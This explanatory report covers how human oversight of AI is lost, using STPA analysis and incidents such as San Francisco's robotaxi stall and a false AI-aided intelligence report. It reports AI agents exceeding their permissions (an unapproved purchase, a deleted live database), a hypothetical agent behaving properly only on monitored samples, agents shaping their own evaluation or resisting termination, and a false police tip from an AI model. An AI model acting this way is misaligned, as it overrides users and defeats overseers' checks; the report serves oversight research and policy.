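# Loss of human oversight over AI systems, its risks to public order and safety, and what governments propose

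## What human oversight of AI is, and what it means to lose it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people understand, check, overrule or stop an AI system. A doctor who reads a brain scan before accepting the software's finding provides such oversight, as does a regulator who can order a product out of use. Lawmakers rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires people to oversee the systems that the law classes as high-risk, because technical safeguards do not remove all the danger. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found the same reliance in American policy and in the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They also found a good deal of confusion about what the term covers.

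Oversight can also exist only on paper. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity by someone who holds the role, is trained for it and has the support of their organisation. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a supervisor who has the responsibility but lacks the means to reduce harm provides no oversight.

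### Who oversees a system in use

Responsibility for oversight falls on four parties. The developer, the organisation that builds the AI model or system, can retrain, redesign or withdraw it. It can see patterns across many customers but rarely sees the individual case. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, police force or transport company, decides where it runs, who watches it and when to suspend it. The individual operator sees the case at hand and can correct an output, halt a process or call for help. Public authorities set the rules, demand reports and can impose penalties or bans, but they usually know the least about how the system runs day to day.

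Gaube and colleagues use a hospital example to show how these powers fit together. An AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. The radiologist notices a wrong result and corrects the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer, reviewing many such reports, spots a trend. A committee then restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor, which may retrain it. Because the radiologist cannot repair the model and the vendor cannot help the patient being treated, each depends on the other to pass information along. A hospital with excellent radiologists but no route for reporting errors therefore has a serious gap in its oversight.

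### Oversight, control and the person in the loop

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures by acting before or during operation, from oversight, which works after the event or at the level of policy. Oversight finds failures, repairs them and gives people reasons to avoid more. For example, a car's fuel injector pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. A right to appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer is a form of oversight.

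The line between oversight and control can depend on how one describes the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line is either a component of one larger system or an outside check on the machinery. Most writers, including Gaube and colleagues, use "oversight" broadly enough to include stepping in while the system runs, which is the practical usage. The narrower distinction is still a good way to test whether a proposed safeguard would stop harm or only discover it. Even an excellent monthly audit of refused loans could discover a wrongful refusal only after it happened.

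Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The difference is clearest when the person is not paying attention. An AI agent, for example, is a system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. If an agent starts a bank transfer while its supervisor is at lunch, the transfer waits if it needs the supervisor's approval, but goes through if the supervisor is only on the loop.

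Requiring human approval slows work down, because tasks must wait for a person to review them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that this bottleneck can give organisations a reason to reduce the range of actions that people check. It proposes software that pauses only the action awaiting approval and continues with any work that does not depend on it.

### Four ways to lose oversight

Sometimes nobody oversees a system, even though people have been assigned to do so. If a hiring system has two official overseers, for example, each may assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk when they tried out their template for documenting oversight on a hiring case, where responsibility was spread thinly between two designated people.

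Sometimes the person assigned to oversee a system approves its output without checking it. For example, a caseworker with a daily quota might accept every recommendation without opening the file. This happens partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and partly because targets reward speed. Manheim and Homewood also describe systems that include a person merely "to check a box", with no real provision for that person to disagree. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses the phrase "liability sponge", from Fink's legal analysis of Article 14, for a human overseer in this position, who takes the blame for failures that he or she could not realistically have prevented.

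Even a conscientious supervisor can lose control of AI systems that act faster than a person can respond. A group of trading agents, for example, could drain a market of liquidity before the supervisor has finished reading the first alert. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classifies this kind of runaway competition as accidental, since it can arise from interactions among several systems even when none of them is working against its owners. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds the problem of scale, as agents may start subagents of their own and leave one person supervising many agents.

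Finally, a system may act outside its permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates a system's permissions (what it has authority to do) from its affordances (what its surroundings make it possible for it to do). It cites a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item, although its training was supposed to make it ask before any purchase. It also cites a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Both systems had the technical means to do what their users had not allowed, because an instruction narrows a system's permissions without changing its affordances.

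These failures need different remedies. If a system finishes its work in milliseconds, naming a person responsible for it does not give that person time to intervene. A faster stop button helps only if the overseer is paying attention.

### The timing condition

Where a system acts without waiting for approval, human oversight can prevent serious harm only if people are quick enough. The condition is:

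time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm occurs

Both sides measure time from the moment the system begins to go wrong, which may be well before anyone receives a signal. The sum on the left is the intervention time.

Nuclear engineers have used a similar rule for years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what plant crews do by hand during a fire, defines the available time as the period from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts. The crew must complete diagnosis and implementation within that period. Diagnosis includes the decision to act, and implementation includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and confirming that the action worked. Software can require similar steps, such as finding the person who holds the password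 or checking that no second copy is still running. The nuclear calculation starts at the cue, but for AI the time to notice a problem must also be counted, because the cue may come late.

The same guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown the action is feasible. Reliability means that different crews can repeat it within the available time, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One successful shutdown drill under easy conditions is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

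In a hypothetical case, a payments agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts, and the losses become serious after ten minutes. The alert arrives after four minutes, the duty manager takes five to decide, and an engineer needs three to cut off the agent's access. The response takes twelve minutes, which is two minutes too long to prevent serious losses, even though nobody delayed. A cap on the number of transfers per minute would lengthen the time until serious harm, and an automatic pause would shorten the intervention time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the human response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Requiring approval for each transfer would remove the need to intervene before losses mount, but transfers would have to wait in a queue.

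Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a late stop may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences intact, and *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks will work for agents that take irreversible actions. If the first wrong action is itself the serious harm, as when an agent destroys the only copy of a hospital's records, there may be almost no time to intervene, and only a limit set beforehand will help.

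### What researchers mean by loss of control

Most researchers use "loss of control" to mean something much more serious than a momentary lapse in oversight, such as an AI agent buying the wrong groceries, though they disagree on how much more serious.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which general-purpose AI runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. It distinguishes these scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of today's systems. The 2025 edition had referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues criticised for leaving unclear whether a very expensive recovery counted; the 2026 definition includes such cases. The experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some consider outcomes as extreme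 as human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a hypothetical state in which a system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. This looks close to Bengio's wording in the Safety Report, but it refers to the operator where the Safety Report says "anyone". If a company could not rein in its own agent but the firm that rents it computing power could easily switch the agent off, the think tank's definition would arguably count this as a loss of control, while the Safety Report's would not.

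Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pair the definition with a warning scale. Level 0 is normal operation. At Level 1, worrying signs such as deception or attempts to avoid shutdown appear only in research. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 involves consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that loss of control in 2026 is a gradual erosion of oversight that is already happening, although the definition begins with the word "hypothetical". In the same Q&A, Verma said that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. The report's summary of the levels mentions failed correction only at Level 5, a discrepancy that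 would have to be resolved before legal duties could be tied to the scale.

Stix and colleagues went at the question from the other end and asked what kind of event people describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail to support an estimate of economic damage. They then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave three degrees:

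- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The unapproved purchase and the deleted database belong here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios, all of human extinction, fall here.

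Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, although it appears in the list. They set the threshold at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a 2011 American assessment of national risks. They argue that writers on the subject must have larger events in mind, because every concrete scenario exceeds that threshold.

The vocabulary is useful, but there is little evidence for the boundary. The least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues plotted would cost about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so the scenarios would fit a line at $10 billion just as well. Writers who imagine an AI disaster also tend to imagine a large one. And because Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, as they acknowledge, their graph cannot show an event that is minor but persistent, or one that is severe but brief.

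### Why the definitions differ, and what follows for policy

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the case of the deleted database, since the user could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something larger, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the European market.

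Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further than a literal reading of the Code. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it without any machine gaining it, because AI has disrupted something they rely on. On this view, loss of control has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. The definition covers slow, undramatic damage that the others miss, but it is so broad that many failed plans would count as at least a small loss of control.

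| Definition | An agent deletes a database; people regain control at once | Systems resist removal; recovery is slow and very costly | Recovery is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, to a degree | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A warning sign | Yes | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | No (deviation) | Yes (bounded) | Yes (strict) |
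| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | Yes |

Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. Gruetzemacher is planning for emergencies and adopts the Safety Report's wording because it reserves the response for catastrophic cases. Gruetzemacher then divides those cases in two. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, so the useful work has to be done beforehand, for instance by making sure that people can physically shut down energy infrastructure. Someone who studies early warnings needs a definition that includes small failures, so that they are recorded while they still do little harm.

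A broad definition of loss of control makes today's incidents subject to reporting duties and repairs, but Stix and colleagues fear that it encourages officials to raise false alarms. A narrow definition focuses attention on catastrophe and may leave the deleted databases unrecorded. Stix and colleagues also describe loss of control as a gradual problem in which nobody can easily say when control was lost, so a reporting duty that begins only once recovery is impossible would begin too late. The summary of Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal obligations for each degree of loss of control, because treating them all alike invites both overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious crises. That seems right. The simplest way to do it is to use "failure of oversight" when people can readily recover, and to keep "loss of control" for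 cases where regaining control is very costly or impossible.

Narrower definitions of loss of control can obscure one route to disaster. A briefing from the House of Lords Library, the research service of the British parliament's upper chamber, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, trust the machine too much, or are pushed by competition to automate more than they can oversee. The caseworker with the quota and the supervisor of the trading agents are small examples of what could happen across a whole society. The Safety Report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind. So does *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which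 defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably. The paper assesses 19 studies and rates loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Its evidence ends with systems from mid-2025 and has little bearing on the passive route.

### Public order and public safety

Public order is the normal working of shared life, including streets, essential services, payments and policing. Public safety is the protection of people from death, injury and other serious physical harm. An AI failure can affect one without affecting the other. If shops across a region cannot take card payments for a day, public order suffers, though perhaps nobody gets hurt. An automated insulin pump that delivers the wrong dose endangers its user without disrupting public order.

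Neither depends on reaching the threshold that Stix and colleagues use. A faulty ambulance dispatch system in one city might cost far less than $1.4 billion and be easy to switch off, yet still leave people dying at home. The Safety Report lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could become: how critical the connected services are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. These features apply equally to smaller failures.

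## Tracing how a failure could reach streets, essential services and markets

How much damage a faulty AI system does depends heavily on its surroundings, so anyone tracing the danger has to study the people, services and other machines around the system as well as its software. Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control. Sometimes a part breaks, but an accident can also happen when every part works as designed and the combination is dangerous. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.)

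### How STPA works

The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards. A loss is an outcome that people want to prevent, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions are bad, such as a dispatch screen that shows a busy ambulance as free.
2. Draw the control structure: who gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong or out of date.
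3. Take each instruction, or control action, and ask how it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. The controller may decide badly despite good information, or the information may be false or late. The order may never arrive, or it may arrive and have no effect.

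In the ambulance example, an engineer looking only for broken parts might find nothing. The screen and radio work and the dispatcher follows the rules, but the crew updates its status by hand and forgets to on a busy night. STPA catches this because it requires analysts to check where the dispatcher's information about the fleet comes from. Barrett and colleagues expect unsafe timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent with AI, because people and machines work at such different speeds.

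### A worked example: screening chats for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. When the agent detects a bomb plot, it flags the conversation to a human intelligence officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.

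Other staff act as the controllers. They read samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. If they are unhappy with the results, they can update the agent, change the terms that trigger a flag, add another round of screening or stop using the agent.

All four kinds of unsafe control action can occur here. The controllers may leave a poorly performing agent in service, or update one that was working well and cause errors elsewhere. They may withdraw or repair a failing agent too late, or put a withdrawn one back too soon because they wrongly conclude that it is safe.

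Some explanations are mundane. A checker miscalculates the error rate from the samples, or an update waits for approval while the plotters change their code words. Others depend on the agent's abilities. In one scenario, the agent discovers patterns that predict plots better than the official list of terms and stops flagging some chats that contain listed terms. The controllers notice the missing flags and force the agent back to the list, which makes detection worse. In another, the agent predicts which chats the staff will sample and behaves properly only on those. More sampling would not help much, but a threat reported by an independent source might reveal the problem.

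The example also shows how much the analysis depends on which losses the analysts list at the start. The only one listed here is an explosion. False alarms appear among the system's goals and in one line of the detailed analysis, but not as a loss. If the analysts had added "police raid an innocent household", making the agent more sensitive would also have counted as potentially unsafe, since an alert can send armed officers to someone's home.

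STPA gives no probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that it will find every hazard. They also considered only a simple arrangement in which people control a process containing AI, and left out interactions among several AI agents. That omission matters for markets and traffic, where much of the danger comes from many systems acting at once.

### Eight hazards from the June 2026 study

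Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company. They identified eight hazards:

1. The AI system has more technical permissions than its task requires.
2. Its outputs go into use without an effective independent check.
3. Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated components have filtered them.
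4. The safeguards do not match the system's real abilities or autonomy.
5. The system receives a problem beyond the range for which people have validated it.
6. The system acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
7. The system influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data that people use to evaluate it.
8. The way people have deployed the system creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown.

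The sixth hazard is a breach of the timing condition. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from companies' publications, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. By then the company may already have merged the agent's code into its main software. An overseer could order the right shutdown too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's decision procedure took too long. The proposed remedy is to slow the agent or hold back its outputs until the checks catch up.

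The eighth hazard is easier to overlook because it can develop while everything is going well. Suppose a water company lets an AI system schedule its pumps and, after two good years, stops training staff to do it by hand. The off switch still works, but using it would now interrupt the water supply. Carlucci and colleagues describe technical versions of this problem, in which some programs must cooperate in their own termination and others leave secondary processes running after the main one stops. They propose requiring the developer to restore the ability to shut down safely before the system continues any work that affects safety.

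These two hazards make each other worse. A manager has to stop a fast-moving failure early, with little evidence, but dependence on the system makes every false alarm disruptive, so the manager also has good reason to wait.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic company and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in a real one. They used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios, which a second instance of the model grouped into broader types. The list therefore reflects what the model generated and what its human checkers thought of. The researchers do not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. A hospital or transport authority can best use the eight hazards as a checklist.

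### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

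Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission make it possible to reconstruct the afternoon. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
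| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking the street near that fire; ten minutes later one is still on hold |
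| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by other drivers. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals. It also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times.

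The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city's records show at least four such incidents. SFMTA thinks its count is too low, because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also concedes that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which had already raised emergency calls by about 40%.

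STPA helps explain why a cautious design produced this result. Waiting is usually the safe choice for a single car that is unsure about a junction, but many cars waiting at once are a hazard because ambulances and fire engines need the road. The relevant control actions include confirming a crossing, suspending the service and removing a car. On 20 December, many confirmations and at least one removal came late. The suspension came almost an hour after requests began to surge and could not by itself clear the cars already on the street.

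Waymo may also have kept the confirmation rule too long. It introduced the rule early in its deployment and said afterwards that it was refining it to match its current scale. The rule kept a human in the loop, but the arrangement failed because it lacked capacity. In a hypothetical fleet, 20 employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If the cars send 3,000, the queue grows by 600 an hour however conscientious the staff are. Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the real fleet. SFCTA reported that at a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

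Other causes may explain part of the trouble. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed to the loss of mobile networks, which could have cut cars off from remote staff. Waymo itself attributed the trouble to the backlog. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who handle each car separately could struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

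Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should make them quicker to notice. It has also added a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars ask for help less often. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so it leaves more decisions to the car at the junctions where the designers originally wanted a human check. The 7,000 crossings are somewhat reassuring, although the figure does not separate cars that crossed unaided from those that waited for approval.

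The effect of a larger emergency is still conjecture. Axios raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, since a power cut alone was enough to delay an ambulance by 40 minutes.

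### Fleet stoppages since then

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", AP reported, and some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. An on-screen message told one passenger that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. According to Caixin Global (2026), there were minor collisions but no injuries, and a suspected system failure had triggered the cars' safety stops. Unlike the San Francisco failure, which began with an outside shock that overwhelmed the human helpers, this one is suspected to have started in the fleet's own technology, so extra remote staff might have made little difference.

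Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco traffic again on 4 July 2026, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An alert based on dark traffic signals might not catch either problem. A more general alert might count stationary cars, regardless of why they stopped.

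Cars that keep moving can be dangerous too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and the department said such incursions had recurred despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. It then suspended freeway driving across the country, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A rule that made cars less likely to stop might have helped in December but done harm here, which is why STPA examines both missing and unwanted actions.

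### Power and water

Electricity and water companies run their equipment through industrial control systems, which collect readings from sensors and send commands to pumps, valves and switches. AI can advise the people who operate these systems, and the main danger then is that it misleads them. It can also send commands itself, in which case a mistaken command can reach the equipment before anyone has reviewed it.

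The best-known case of control-room operators being misled involved ordinary software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at an Ohio electricity company stopped working without the operators realising it. Lines failed over the next two hours while they believed the grid was in reasonable condition, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The US-Canadian task force that investigated also blamed overgrown trees, poor training and weak coordination between companies. An AI system that summarised alarms could fail in the same way, and this kind of failure is the third of the eight hazards.

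*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated a more direct route, in which an attacker switches many internet-connected heaters and air conditioners on or off together. It found that the sudden change in demand could cause blackouts. The paper is about hacking, but the grid would respond the same way if a faulty AI service gave thousands of homes the same bad instruction.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with partners in several countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance asks operators of this technology to keep people responsible for safety and to provide a way of running it without AI. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The agencies wrote it to address a foreseeable danger, not in response to an AI-caused blackout. The more extreme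 possibility that people permanently lose control of a power grid to AI is conjecture. Barrett and colleagues mention it among the routes to catastrophe discussed by other writers, but do not explain how it would happen.

### Payments and trading

Harm can spread through markets because many firms react the same way at once. A fall in prices prompts one trading program to sell, which lowers prices further and prompts another to sell. Each firm may stay within its own risk limits, but no firm's overseer controls the whole market.

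Automated trading has already contributed to one such episode. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then largely recovered. Regulators traced the start of the fall to a program that was selling a very large number of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price or time. As other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. Some economists dispute how much the program contributed to the fall. On the regulators' account, it worked as designed, but it was not designed to slow down as prices fell. Knight Capital's loss of more than $400 million in 2012, by contrast, came from a fault in the firm's software.

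In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, making a shock worse. It also worried that many firms could misjudge the same risk because they rely on similar models. The committee was describing what could happen as AI adoption grows, and it reported no crash caused by AI.

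The experimental evidence is less alarming about whether AI traders would copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, put language models through a trading experiment that others had designed for people. The models relied more on their own information than people do and were less inclined to follow the crowd, though they could still herd when the instructions pushed them to maximise profit. But a thousand agents built on the same model could also act alike by independently misreading the same news, and a test of imitation would not reveal that.

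Payments have a similar weakness, because many banks and shops depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and some banks. No AI agent caused that outage, but an AI supplier with as many customers could cause a similar one. It is so far only conjecture that a chain of payment agents could empty accounts across several banks before anyone could intervene.

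### Public information

People decide whether to evacuate, stay indoors or protest partly based on what they read, so a failure in the systems that supply information can quickly lead to public disorder. Recommendation systems, which use AI to choose what each user of a social network sees, have already contributed to such disorder. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024, a false name for the attacker spread online, and riots followed in several towns. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that recommendation algorithms had helped to amplify misleading and hateful posts. Nobody knows how many of the rioters would have stayed at home without that amplification. The algorithms were also working roughly as the companies had designed them to, by promoting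 posts that hold people's attention.

Chatbots could add persuasion to amplification. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study involving the UK's AI Security Institute, tested language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the experiment measured participants' stated opinions on political issues, not whether they would act on them by, for example, joining a riot.

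An AI system that issues official warnings could cause panic more directly. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction. In STPA's terms, the alert was an action that nobody should have taken, and the correction came too late. It is conjecture that an AI agent would make the same mistake, but an agency that gave one access to the alert system would need a way to retract a message in far less than 38 minutes.

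## Checking AI alerts before police or soldiers act on them

The false missile warning in Hawaii frightened people, but nobody used force because of it. When a false alert goes to police or soldiers, they may point guns at someone, make an arrest or launch a missile before anyone corrects it. Before the state uses force on an AI system's output, someone has to establish four things:

1. Where the claim came from. The person deciding needs to know what material the system used, how old it was, and how much of the claim is the system's own inference.
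2. Whether independent evidence supports it. Evidence is independent if it could have shown the claim to be wrong. A second report that merely repeats the first adds nothing.
3. Who may cancel the action, and whether that person is reachable in time.
4. Whether a cancellation has reached the people acting. If officers are already on their way, a cancellation they have not heard about is useless.

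Police who receive an online tip may not know that an AI system wrote it, as with the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026.

### The school alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old named Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty Doritos packet. The school district uses an AI system from the company Omnilert to look for guns in footage from its security cameras, and the system flagged the packet as a possible firearm. Particle News' *Baltimore County orders retraining after AI gun alert misreads Doritos* gives the times from district records:

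| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert |
| About 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The principal, Kate Smith, did not know the alert had been cancelled, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. She contacted the school's own police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. The officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos packet, according to his account in The Baltimore Banner.

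AI caused the original error, which an Omnilert spokesman attributed to the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Human reviewers caught it within about two minutes, but the police came anyway. The armed search therefore resulted from a failure of communication between people. Smith reported the alert 11 minutes after it had become void. Asking about its status could have allowed Smith or the police to prevent the search.

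The company and the school district both said that the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible if the technology means the software that flags possible guns and the staff who review its alerts. But it poorly describes the whole arrangement, which sent armed police to a teenager 17 minutes after the reviewers had decided there was no gun.

The district promised annual retraining and clearer instructions for alerts outside school hours. Training should help, but people would have to remember it on a confusing evening. It would be more reliable to send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and ask each of them to acknowledge it. Police dispatchers could also ask whether a reviewer had confirmed that there was a gun. The system covers more than 7,000 cameras. If each produced even one false alert a year, there would be about 19 a day.

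Dismissing alerts too readily is also dangerous. Education Week (2026) reports that in April 2024 a Dallas student walked through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate in the thigh. The school police blamed "human error". Reviewers therefore need enough time and a clear enough picture to confirm a real gun as well as to cancel a false alert.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

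In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an exclusive for CNN, revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence:

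1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
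5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The chatbot supplied a wrong conclusion, and AI also helped to pass it on. The standard format made it look like the work of a conventional intelligence process, and a commander reading the report had no obvious way to tell which statements came from an intercepted message and which from a chatbot.

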